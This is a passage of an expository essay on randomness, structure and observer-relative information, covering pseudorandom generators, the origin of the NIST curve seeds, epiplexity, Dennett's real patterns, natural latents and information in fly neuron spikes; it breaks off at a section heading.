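Suppose a generator turns a seed of 128 coin flips into a million digits. There are only $2^{128}$ seeds, so the output has a Shannon entropy of at most 128 bits. Its Kolmogorov complexity is at most 128 bits plus the length of the generator, because the seed and the generator are enough to reproduce the digits. By both measures, the string is almost entirely redundant. Yet someone who has the digits and the generator, but not the seed, may find no regularity. They could try one seed after another until the output matched, but a million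 computers that each tried a trillion seeds a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

### Tests that finish in time

Cryptographers judge a generator by the tests it passes. A test $D$ is a program that reads a string and answers 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers 1 for the generator's output $G(s)$, with a random seed $s$, and for a string $u$ of real coin flips:

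$$\left|\,P(D(G(s)) = 1) - P(D(u) = 1)\,\right|$$

A generator is good if this advantage is negligible for every test that runs in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that this is equivalent to requiring that no polynomial-time program can predict the next digit from the earlier ones noticeably better than by guessing.

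A test with no time limit could check whether any seed produces the string. Only one in $2^{999,872}$ million-digit strings would pass, so a string of coin flips would almost never pass.

Digits from a good generator can replace coin flips in any efficient program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of quicksort, a sorting method that makes random choices. If quicksort ran noticeably slower on generated digits, timing it would be a quick test to tell them from coin flips, and digits from a good generator pass every such test.

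Such generators are only conjectured to exist. Whether they do depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Testing a particular generator's output can't prove that it is one either, because there is always another test to try. Lecture slides from UC San Diego call testing for randomness "theoretically impossible".

### Curves that came from a clock

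In 2000, the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves that now secure much of the web. A curve of this kind has an equation of the form $y^2 = x^3 - 3x + b$, with arithmetic modulo a large prime. The standard derives $b$ by putting a published 160-bit seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation.

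Cook (2026) explains in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that nearly every value of $b$ seems to be secure, but that someone could in principle have engineered a weak one. The NSA could have tried different seeds until the hash gave a value it liked, and it had put a backdoor in another standard. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who produced the seeds, remembered hashing a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but nobody could find a sentence that hashed to the seeds.

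In October 2026, a team at the AI company Anthropic used its Claude model to find out how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves were generated. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator in the Unix standard. The program that generated them started drand48 from the computer's clock, which counts seconds, and took 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed until one gave a valid curve. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda confirmed this with his own version of the program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

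| Curve | Clock time at the start (UTC) | Candidate that became the seed |
|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th |

A match like this is very unlikely to be luck. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. If we allow 10,000 candidates for each second, drand48 could have produced about $6 \times 10^{11}$ of the $1.5 \times 10^{48}$ possible 160-bit strings. The chance that a truly random string is among them is less than one in $10^{36}$. Even if the team had tried a billion different generators, a single match would be overwhelming evidence against luck.

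The number of possible seeds also matters for security. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to find a seed that produces a curve from a hypothetical weak class, but their method needed about 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed. Valsorda calculates that the NSA had barely 30, too few for the method to work, even if it could pick any second in those two years (26 bits) and any of the first 16 usable candidates (4 bits).

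Some of the record still looks random. Valsorda's program accepts 21 candidates from the six starting times he lists, but only 10 of those candidates appear in the standards. The gaps are irregular, and he found no good explanation for them.

The seeds looked patternless because people did not know which program had produced them. Once someone suspects drand48, one modern computer can check every second of those two years within a day. The hard part was thinking of the right program, and Cook notes that this took both cleverness and a lot of brute force. The output of a cryptographic generator, by contrast, should look patternless even to someone who knows the program and lacks only the seed.

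### What a limited model can use

Mutual information does not reflect how much computation is needed to use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but the eavesdropper may be unable to use any of that information.

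Their alternative starts from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of models that an observer is able to use. Each model takes an input $x$, or no input, and gives a probability for every value of $y$. The usable information is the amount by which the input improves the predictions of the best model in the family:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \min_{f \in \mathcal V} E\left[-\log_2 f(y \mid x)\right]$$

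$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the same average for the best model that gets no input. If the family contains every possible model, the usable information equals the mutual information.

Processing can increase usable information. Suppose an engineer has both the digit sent and the digit received on the line that flips 11% of its digits, and wants a model to predict whether the line flipped the digit. The two digits together determine the answer, so their mutual information with the flip is 0.4999 bit. But suppose the model can only give each digit a weight, add the results and turn the total into a probability. A flip is equally likely whether the digit received is 1 or 0, and the same is true of the digit sent, so no choice of weights helps and the usable information is zero. If the engineer first computes a new digit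 that is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match, the usable information for the same family of models is the full 0.4999 bit.

Xu and colleagues say that computation can "create usable information" in this way, so the data processing inequality fails for their measure. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead says that processing only makes existing information more usable. Both descriptions fit the example, in which the mutual information was 0.4999 bit before and after processing. The inequality still holds for mutual information, which is a different quantity from usable information.

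*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". The phrase recalls Searle, but the observer here is a set of functions, so a thermostat could count as an observer and no conscious agent has to interpret anything.

### A time limit on the two-part code

Finzi and colleagues criticize this measure because it limits how long a model takes to run but not how long it takes to find, and because it measures how unpredictable the data are but not how much structure the model has to contain. To separate unpredictability from structure, they put a time limit on the two-part code, which describes data by giving a model and then the details that the model leaves open.

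Let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the set of programs that can do two things within $T$ steps, produce samples from a probability distribution and calculate the probability of any given string. For a random variable $X$, in practice usually a whole dataset, they choose the program with the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\left\{\,|P| + E\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

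The length of the program, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$, is the epiplexity and counts as structure. The second term, $H_T(X) = E[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, is the time-bounded entropy and counts as randomness. Fair coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program gives every string the same probability. A variable that is always 010101... or 101010... also has almost none, because its rule is short too.

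The requirement to calculate probabilities matters for pseudorandom output. A program can quickly produce perfect samples by running the generator on random seeds, but to calculate the probability of a particular string, it would have to find out how many seeds produce that string. Limiting the running time in Kolmogorov's definition would not be enough to make the output count as random, because the generator is a short, fast program that prints it.

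For a generator that stretches $k$ digits into $n$ and allows an advantage of at most $\varepsilon(k)$, Finzi and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time observer faces

$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon(k) < H_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \le n + c$$

$$S_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \le c + n\varepsilon(k)$$

where $U_k$ is a random seed and $c$ is a constant. Nearly all the output counts as randomness and almost none as structure, although its Shannon entropy is at most $k$.

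The proof turns a good model into a test that distinguishes the generator's output from coin flips. Suppose an efficient model gave the generator's output much higher probabilities than a fair coin does. We could then test whether the model makes a string at least $2^t$ times as probable as a fair coin does. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most one string in $2^t$ can pass, and coin flips pass with a chance of at most $2^{-t}$. If the generator is good, its output passes with a chance of at most $2^{-t} + \varepsilon$. Adding up these chances for every $t$ shows that the model saves no more than about $1 + n\varepsilon$ bits on average, and a saving of one bit doesn't make up for the extra length of a longer program.

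Running a generator therefore increases the time-bounded entropy from about $k$ bits to about $n$, even though nothing is random after the seed is chosen. Finzi and colleagues describe this as creating information by computation. Their guarantee for structure is much weaker. Assuming that one-way functions exist, they proved that the epiplexity of some variables grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, which they acknowledge is very modest.

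### Rows of cells and games of chess

Nobody can search all programs, so both quantities were estimated by training neural networks. The quicker method uses the loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode each new piece of data using the network's predictions. Adding up how far the loss was above its final value throughout training gives a rough estimate of how much the network absorbed. A slower method builds an explicit code for the trained network. The quicker method's estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank similar datasets in the same order.

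In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues gave the networks a random row of 64 cells, each on or off, and had them predict the row after 48 steps of a fixed rule. At each step, the rule sets every cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The dataset had 100 million tokens (here, the symbols the network reads and predicts), and the experiment compared three of the 256 possible rules. Rule 15 produces simple repeating behaviour, and the networks soon predicted it perfectly, with little epiplexity. The networks made no progress on rule 30, so that rule had maximal time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel and collide, and the networks kept improving slowly as they got more computation. It had intermediate entropy and high epiplexity.

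For Shannon, all three cases are the same. The starting row determines the final row, so the conditional entropy is zero.

However, the result depends on more than a time limit. An ordinary program can apply any of these rules directly with $48 \times 64 = 3{,}072$ updates per example, far less work than a neural network does to make its prediction. Under the formal definition, a program of a few lines would fit within the time limit and leave no randomness in any of the three datasets. The experiment shows how random the data appear when networks of this kind have to predict the final row directly.

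Another of their experiments supports this. It also used rule 54, but some networks wrote out the intermediate rows. With little computation, these networks did worse than those that predicted the last row directly. For the networks predicting directly, epiplexity rose with more computation. Beyond a threshold, writing out the rows became the better method, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. The networks writing out the rows had probably learned the short rule itself and no longer needed the catalogue of travelling patterns.

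The order of the data can also matter. The team trained networks on a large collection of chess games, with either the moves or the final position first. Shannon entropy is the same in both orders. But it is easy to calculate the position from the moves and hard to work out the moves from the position, and with enough computation the position-first order had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the networks trained with the position first did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and significantly better at judging which player was ahead. This is some evidence that epiplexity measures knowledge a network can reuse, but it comes from one pair of datasets. The team also stresses that high epiplexity does not guarantee good results on any particular task.

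With natural data, the estimates depend on how the data are divided, just as the entropy of the roulette wheel depended on the choice of grain. In a comparison of text, chess and small images at a budget of $6 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, text had the most epiplexity and images the least. More than 99% of the information in the images counted as random, mostly because the exact pixels are unpredictable. But in a larger extrapolation, images had significantly more epiplexity when a learned code first grouped the pixels into larger units.

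### Whether one time limit is special

Finzi and colleagues conclude that "information is observer dependent", because the same object can be random for one observer and structured for another. But given a random variable, a universal computer and a time limit, the epiplexity is a definite number, whether or not anybody works it out. The observer is only a limit on the number of steps, so epiplexity is relative in the way velocity is, not in Searle's sense.

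The reply establishes a fact for every time limit, but it leaves open whether any one limit separates signal from noise absolutely. One option is to set no limit, which returns us to Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures, on which a generator's output is nearly all redundant. But no physical system could use that redundancy if doing so took trillions of years, so having no limit is a poor standard for what brains or machines can find.

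Polynomial time is a better candidate. Ordinary computers can imitate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so the class of polynomial-time programs does not depend on which of them we choose. But the definition describes what happens as seeds get longer without limit. It does not apply to a single generator with a fixed 128-bit seed, because trying every seed takes a fixed number of steps. Quantum computers would also change the answer for some generators, such as those that rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Cryptographers use other boundaries too. Ralph Merkle proposed a scheme in 1978 that relies only on a quadratic gap, in which an eavesdropper needs roughly the square of the time that the users need. Finzi and colleagues think that many such gaps matter for machine learning.

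The user of a signal can also set the limit on computation. A frog, for example, has to recognise a fly before the fly escapes. This limit is a fact about the frog and its prey, not a matter of interpretation, but it differs between animals.

How much the choice matters depends on the data. Take the million digits from the 128-bit seed, and suppose that nothing works better than trying seeds. An observer with limited time can check only some of them, and saves bits only when the right seed is among those. The times in the table are for the million computers that each try a trillion seeds a second:

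| Seeds checked | Time needed | Average bits to describe the output |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{108}$ | 10 million years | 999,999 |
| $2^{118}$ | 10 billion years | 999,024 |
| $2^{127}$ | 5 trillion years | about 500,000 |
| $2^{128}$ | 11 trillion years | 128 |

A laptop and a national laboratory differ enormously in computing power, but both are far above the first row, so the string is random to within a bit for either. The exact limit doesn't matter here, because every limit anyone could reach gives the same answer.

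For natural data, by contrast, Finzi and colleagues expect epiplexity generally to rise and time-bounded entropy to fall as the available computation grows, so that some of what looks random with little computation becomes structure with more. When they extrapolated from the regular improvement of networks with size and data, the epiplexity of a fixed dataset levelled off. That level is not a general boundary between structure and noise, because it applies only to neural networks of the kind they studied. They point out that with vastly more computation a much simpler program might reproduce the data, perhaps by simulating the underlying physics. The same thing happened on a small scale with rule 54, where the estimated structure kept growing until the networks had enough computation to apply the rule itself.

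## Whether different observers find the same patterns

Two observers with the same computing power might still find different patterns in the same data. Scientists often test a pattern by asking whether others would find it independently. If that is a good test, it could separate structure from noise without anyone first choosing a source, a universal computer or a time limit.

### An unexplained 3.5 kelvin

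In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, radio astronomers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, measured more noise in their antenna than they could explain. Engineers express the strength of such noise as the temperature of an object that would radiate that much. The antenna registered 6.7 kelvin when pointed straight up. The atmosphere accounted for 2.3 and the antenna itself for about 0.9, which left 3.5. The excess was the same in every direction and season, and it remained after they removed the pigeons nesting in the antenna.

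Physicists at Princeton University were also building an antenna, to look for radiation left over from a hot, dense early universe. The two groups heard of each other's work and published together in 1965. The hiss is now known as the cosmic microwave background, and it is some of the strongest evidence for the Big Bang. Edward Ohm, an engineer at Bell, had already measured about 3 kelvin too much in 1961, but his margin of error was about as large, so he had no reason to look for a source.

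The radiation reaching the antenna was the same before and after 1965. It is still noise to someone trying to receive a faint satellite signal. Astronomers and satellite engineers can disagree about whether to keep or remove it and still agree on its temperature, which is about 2.7 kelvin according to later measurements.

The cloud chamber has a similar history, which Montuschi retells in *Order, Disorder, Noise* from the work of the historian Peter Galison. C. T. R. Wilson built the chamber to recreate clouds and rain in a laboratory. His photographs of the artificial clouds showed the tracks of charged particles, and physicists began using the chamber to study those. They treated the clouds he had wanted to understand as background. Montuschi concludes that calling something noise is a judgement that depends on the inquiry, though she adds that the clouds themselves stay the same.

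### Every pattern at some level of noise

The philosopher McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, argues that data never favour one pattern over another. He was answering James Bogen and James Woodward, who held that scientific theories explain stable "phenomena" that belong to nature, and that scientists detect phenomena as patterns in data. McAllister's objection is that we can write any data set $E$ as the sum of any pattern $A$ and a remainder:

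$$E(x) = A(x) + R_A(x)$$

Observations of Mars's orbit, for example, contain a circle plus a large remainder, an ellipse plus a small one, and a complicated curve that passes through every observation and leaves no remainder. Which of these patterns is the phenomenon?

McAllister concluded that each investigator stipulates which patterns count as phenomena. Simplicity doesn't narrow the choice enough, because doubling the height of a simple pattern gives another simple pattern, so infinitely many remain. Limiting the size of the remainder, the part of the data that the pattern leaves out, requires somebody to choose the limit. Using our best theories to pick the patterns would be circular, because Bogen and Woodward wanted phenomena to be what theories explain.

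McAllister (2009) later went further, arguing in *What do patterns in empirical data tell us* that every pattern in a data set is evidence of some structure in the world, however large the remainder. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are. His best example is the height of the sea. Mean sea level is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. It is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because the Earth's mass is unevenly distributed, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end because of local factors such as currents and water density. Oceanographers treat all three patterns as real, and the remainder for each one includes the other two.

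This example shows that one data set can contain several real patterns, but not that every pattern is as good as these. Suppose oceanographers record each height to the nearest centimetre. The heights span about 20 kilometres, so each takes about 21 bits. If they first subtract the equatorial bulge, the rest spans perhaps 200 metres, and each height takes about 14 bits. If they instead subtract an imaginary bulge at the poles, the rest spans 40 kilometres, and each height takes 22 bits. Both bulges are "in" the data in McAllister's sense, but over a million measurements, subtracting the real one saves more than six million bits, while subtracting the imaginary one adds a million.

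In a 2003 article, McAllister claimed that empirical data are random in Kolmogorov's sense, and therefore incompressible. Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe replied that real data sets can be compressed with a method close to minimum description length. McAllister (2005), in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data*, answered that compression by this method is different from algorithmic compression. That answer is weak, because the compressed message is enough to rebuild the data exactly, so the message and its decoder together form a program that prints the data. If the message saves more bits than the decoder takes up, the data are compressible in Kolmogorov's sense too.

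McAllister's case is stronger on the question of where to stop. An oceanographer who studies the Earth's rotation needs only the bulge, while a ship's pilot needs the tides. Compression rules out the polar bulge for both, but it doesn't determine which of the good patterns each should care about.

### Dennett's bar codes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made compression the test of whether a pattern is real in his article "Real Patterns" (1991). He printed frames of 900 dots, each showing the same bar code of ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, with a different share of the dots flipped at random. One way to transmit a frame is to send its colours dot by dot, which takes 900 bits. Another is to send the recipe for the bar code, which takes a few dozen bits, and then a list of corrections. The corrections cost as much per dot as Shannon's entropy for a coin with that bias:

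| Dots flipped | Cost of corrections per dot | Corrections for 900 dots |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 bit | 73 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bit | 422 bits |
| 25% | 0.81 bit | 730 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 900 bits |

On Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone finds that description. The bar code is therefore real at 25% noise, even for someone who sees only speckles, but at 50% noise, describing the data as a noisy bar code saves nothing. Agreement between observers is evidence that a pattern is real, but it doesn't make the pattern real.

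Dennett also thought two observers could track different patterns in the same dots and both profit by betting on them. Suppose one observer's pattern is wrong about 10% of the dots and another's is wrong about a different 10%. Each can win nine bets in ten, although their patterns contradict each other on a fifth of the dots. Dennett cared about this case because he thought our descriptions of one another's beliefs are patterns of this kind. Two people might attribute different beliefs to the same man, each predict most of what he does, and find no further fact about which is right.

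The two dot patterns, however, conflict less than they seem to. Someone who knows both can be certain of the dots where they agree and is uncertain only about the one-fifth where they differ. Corrections then take 0.20 bit per dot instead of 0.47. Both patterns are real by Dennett's test, but together they describe the dots better than either does alone. Disagreement between successful observers can therefore be a reason to combine their patterns, as with the oceanographers, and the choice between them need not be arbitrary.

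Later writers mostly accept compressibility as part of the test but doubt that it is enough. Dennett's test also requires a real pattern to be projectable, meaning that it continues to hold in new data. The curve through every observation of Mars fails this requirement because it gives no reason to expect the next observation anywhere in particular. James Ladyman and Don Ross, who think that reality consists of structures rather than individual things, tightened both conditions in 2007. They require that a pattern be projectable from some physically possible point of view, whether or not anyone occupies it, and that it track something that nobody could track without it. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, considers how physics can describe the same matter as particles at one scale and as a continuous fluid at another, and argues that real patterns are only part of the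 explanation.

The demand for new data matters because people find patterns so easily. Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns*, on the work of the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, describes researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found what looked like activity. A scan involves thousands of small volumes of tissue, and with 8,000 tests at a threshold of one in a thousand, about eight will pass by luck. Any laboratory that repeated the procedure would also find "activity", but in different places, so the laboratories would agree that there was a pattern but not on what it was.

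McAllister objects in his 2026 chapter that no such criterion separates real patterns from the rest. He reasonably insists that a criterion must not assume we already know which structures the world contains. Compression and projection meet this requirement because both can be checked against data alone. They depend on a code and on a choice of which new data to collect, which leaves room for dispute in close cases, as it did for sophistication, though the polar bulge is not a close case.

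### Concepts that any observer could translate

Observers can agree on every prediction but use different concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one observer's concepts must still be translatable into another's. A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations, such as the bias of a coin.

Take two well-separated chunks of gas in the same container, with detailed states $X_1$ and $X_2$. A chemist summarises what they have in common by a latent $\Lambda$, the temperature. Her latent is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

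$$I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) = 0 \quad \text{(mediation)}$$

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0 \quad \text{(redundancy)}$$

Mediation means that, given the temperature, neither chunk of gas carries any further information about the other. Redundancy means that the temperature can be worked out from either chunk alone. A real gas meets both conditions approximately.

Suppose an alien makes the same predictions about the chunks, using its own latent that also mediates between them. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the chemist's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the alien's, whichever one the alien uses, if and only if hers is natural.

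One direction follows because the temperature can be read from either chunk, so it is part of what the chunks share. Everything they share goes through the alien's latent, so that latent must determine the temperature. For the other direction, the alien could use the whole state $X_1$ as its latent, which mediates trivially because someone who knows $X_1$ has nothing more to learn about it. If the chemist's latent is a function of every latent the alien could use, it must be a function of $X_1$ and, by the same argument, of $X_2$, which is the redundancy condition.

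The theorem also holds approximately. In one worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bit about the majority in the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that for anyone who knows the coin's bias, the average uncertainty about Carol's majority is at most about 0.12 bit.

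The theorem covers every observer who makes the same predictions and can explain how the two parts of the world are connected. The objections concern how often these conditions hold.

### How much two views can share

Exact natural latents almost never exist. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a 2026 post, explains why using the example of two people who see a fair binary digit. If both always see the same digit, they share exactly one bit. If one of them has a 1% chance of seeing an unrelated random digit instead, the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bit, but the information that both can compute with certainty falls to zero, because every combination of digits is possible.

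If the two digits differ 10% of the time, there are three reasonable answers to how much the two people share:

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| What both can compute with certainty | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.531 |
| Simplest latent that explains all their agreement | 0.873 |

The latent variable in the last row is a hidden fair binary digit sent to each person over a separate line that flips it 5.3% of the time. It contains more information than the two people share, because it also settles cases that neither person can settle alone.

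*Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a sequel, derives a rule that connects the errors in the two conditions. For any latent over any two views,

$$I(\Lambda;X_2 \mid X_1) + I(\Lambda;X_1 \mid X_2) = I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2) - I(X_1;X_2) + I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The left side adds up what each person would still learn about the latent from the other's view. The last term is the agreement that the latent does not explain. For the hidden digit, that term is zero, so the left side is $0.873 - 0.531 = 0.342$ bit, or 0.17 bit per person.

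For two views with normally distributed noise, a latent variable that explains all the agreement between them leaves each observer missing some information about that variable. The missing amount approaches half a bit as the views become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical. Observers can reduce it by accepting some unexplained agreement. At a correlation of 0.9, the best compromise leaves each observer missing about 0.18 bit, with about 0.18 bit of agreement unexplained.

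The sequel concludes that two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept. That is true in this model, but the information each one lacks is often small compared with what they share. A thousand flips give Carol about 4.4 bits about the bias of her coin, and another person's thousand flips would add half a bit. They would add much less to the coarser question of which side the coin favours. This may be one reason why people who see different things can share words such as "biased" more exactly than measurements.

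A second weakness is that the theorem assumes identical predictions, and nearly identical ones are not always enough. Wentworth and Lorell found a counterexample themselves, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. One agent is almost sure that a channel transmits a million random digits perfectly, and the other is almost sure that the channel's output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits on a standard measure, but the first agent's natural latent is the whole million-digit message and the second agent's is empty.

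The example is less worrying for observers who can see what happens. Fifty matching digits would bring the doubter to even odds, and ten more would make it about a thousand to one that the channel works, so the agents disagree about what the parts of the world share only until they look. Still, the example shows that similar predictions need not imply similar concepts. Some of the surrounding theory is also unsettled. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, reports that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that an earlier result about constructing such latents was wrong, and proves a replacement that uses a different measure of error.

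Objectivity depends most on the assumption that the observers agree on what they are predicting and how to divide it into parts. Wentworth argues in *The Plan* (2025) that the chaotic motion of a gas soon wipes out everything an observer could use to predict it except its energy, volume and number of particles, whatever kind of mind the observer has. But in Jaynes's invented example, the proportions of soluble and insoluble argon also persist. A chemist who has never heard of Whifnium does not observe solubility, so her predictions and latents leave out these proportions. A chemist who has Whifnium does observe it and needs another concept. Both are right about the gas, and the theorem applies to them only where their observations overlap.

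A commenter on Wentworth's post raises a different objection, that concepts such as love and humour may be natural only for minds built like ours. The theorem is consistent with this. If an alien can predict human behaviour in as much detail as we can, and can explain how the parts of that behaviour are related, it must have information from which it could work out any natural latent we use. But it need not have a separate concept for that latent, and the theorem doesn't imply that it would find humour worth tracking.

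### Networks that researchers trained separately

Artificial networks can be used to test many observers for convergence at once. Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and three colleagues as evidence that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. The paper's "platonic representation hypothesis" predicts that as networks improve and learn to do more tasks, the similarities they represent between things will approach a common pattern that reflects the world behind the data.

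Huh and his colleagues tested whether models trained on different kinds of data find the same patterns by giving pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each of about a thousand items, they found the ten nearest other items in each model's internal activity, then counted how many of the ten were the same for both models. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely. But the best score was about 0.16, or between one and two neighbours in ten, compared with 0.01 by chance. The researchers left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement hidden by noise or mostly disagreement.

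Later work found much closer agreement between models of the same kind. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell translated the numerical codes that one text model gives to passages into those of another, without any matched examples to learn from. This worked only because the two sets of codes have similar shapes. But networks can agree on the answers without sharing much internal geometry. Lässig's digit networks trained without dropout did the task about as well as the others, but their internal geometry was far less consistent from one network to the next.

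Some of the reported convergence comes from the measuring method. One common score, centred kernel alignment, compares how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. For two tables of unrelated random numbers with $n$ inputs and $p$ units each, the score is about $p/(p+n)$. With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for 100 units and 0.80 for 4,000, so larger networks will seem to converge even if they have nothing in common. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić corrected such scores by comparing them with scores from shuffled data. The apparent convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared, but models of pictures and models of text still agreed about which items are near neighbours, a more local agreement than the original hypothesis suggested.

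### What the observers have in common

Even real agreement could come from something the observers share besides the world. Many of the models in these studies have similar designs, and the language models learned from overlapping collections of text. The captions were written by people, who described what interested them in the pictures. If a vision model and a language model both place dogs near wolves, that may be because dogs resemble wolves, or because people who choose and describe pictures tend to group them together.

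Agreement between observers is stronger evidence for a pattern when what they share would be unlikely to produce that agreement by itself. Penzias and Wilson were trying to get rid of the hiss in their antenna and had no theory to explain it. The Princeton group had a theory but no measurement. Neither group's interests would have produced the other's result, so their agreement was strong evidence. When two language models trained on much the same web pages agree, their agreement is good evidence of what those pages contain, but weaker evidence that the pattern exists outside them.

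A better test would vary the data, the design and the training goal separately, and see which similarities remain. Wentworth proposes a similar test, which would train networks of several designs on different records of physical systems, such as video, and look for what they represent in common. If networks trained without any human descriptions still divided the world into the same objects as we do, shared text could not explain the match. Human interests might still influence the result to some extent, because people decide where to point the camera and what the network should predict.

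## What it means to say that a brain processes information

Neurons signal to one another mainly with spikes, brief electrical pulses that are all alike, so whatever a neuron transmits this way must lie in the number and timing of its spikes. Neuroscientists say that spikes carry information about the world, and they can calculate the amount in bits with Shannon's formulas. These formulas require a source and a definition of noise, and in a laboratory the experimenter supplies both.

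### A fly and a screen of moving stripes

*Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains* (Strong, Koberle and colleagues, 1998) measured the information in the spikes of H1, a single neuron in a fly's visual system. H1 fires faster when the whole scene moves horizontally inward and slower when it moves outward, and it helps the fly steer. The researchers held a fly still in front of a screen on which vertical stripes moved left and right at random.

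Their procedure, the direct method, has four steps:

1. Divide the recording into slots of 3 milliseconds and write 1 for a slot with a spike and 0 for a slot without. A stretch of 30 milliseconds becomes a "word" of ten digits, one of 1,024 possible words.
2. Count how often each word occurs while the stripes move in many different ways. The entropy of these frequencies, per second, is the total entropy.
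3. Show the same sequence of movements over and over. For each moment in the sequence, collect the words that H1 produced there on different runs and calculate their entropy. The average over all moments is the noise entropy.
4. Subtract the noise entropy from the total.

If $S$ is the movement on the screen and $R$ is the spike train, this is Shannon's $I(S;R) = H(R) - H(R \mid S)$. Strong and colleagues found a total entropy of 157 bits a second and a noise entropy of about 79. That leaves 78 bits a second of information about the movement, or 1.8 bits per spike. About half of H1's entropy is signal, as it is for the line that flips 11% of its digits.

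Estimating the entropy directly takes a lot of data. A word of 100 milliseconds has about 200,000 likely forms, and it would take over five hours even to record that many words. The team therefore calculated the entropy from parts of the recording of different sizes and extrapolated to an infinite recording. They checked the result using the probability that two randomly chosen words are identical, which gives a lower bound on the entropy and needs less data.

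They then varied the width of the slots. With 800-millisecond slots, the method only counts spikes, about thirty at a time, while with 2-millisecond slots it records when each one occurs. As the slots narrowed, the entropy rose about fortyfold, and roughly half of it was information at every width. *Symbols and synergy in a neural code*, a follow-up on the same neuron, found that a single spike gives 1.53 bits. At 37 spikes a second, independent spikes would carry 56 bits a second, but the whole train carried 75. The remaining quarter of the information depends on patterns of several spikes.

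Strong and colleagues stress that their method needs no hypothesis about what the spikes stand for. This makes the figure trustworthy, but it also means that the figure cannot be used to determine what, if anything, the spikes stand for. If the fly's muscles responded to H1 in exactly the wrong way, the neuron would still carry 78 bits a second.

### What the experimenter repeats

In the direct method, noise is whatever differs between runs when the movement on the screen is the same. Suppose something else also varied from run to run, such as the fly's temperature or its attempts to move its legs. Call it $M$. The noise entropy then divides in two:

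$$H(R \mid S) = I(R;M \mid S) + H(R \mid S,M)$$

The first term is information about $M$, which the experimenter counted as noise because $M$ was not repeated. An experimenter who repeated $M$ and varied the stripes would count that term as signal.

The experimenter also chooses how much of the stimulus to repeat. If each run used the same movements but a fresh pattern of stripes, any effect of the stripes on H1 would count as noise. Strong and colleagues acknowledge that their figures depend on the viewing conditions. Nemenman, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck (2004) recorded from H1 in more natural conditions, with a motor rotating the fly outdoors among bushes, but they too had to repeat a sequence to estimate the noise.

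The neurons that receive H1's spikes cannot perform this subtraction, because they get each spike train only once and a free-flying fly never sees exactly the same movements twice.

### Movements that looked like noise

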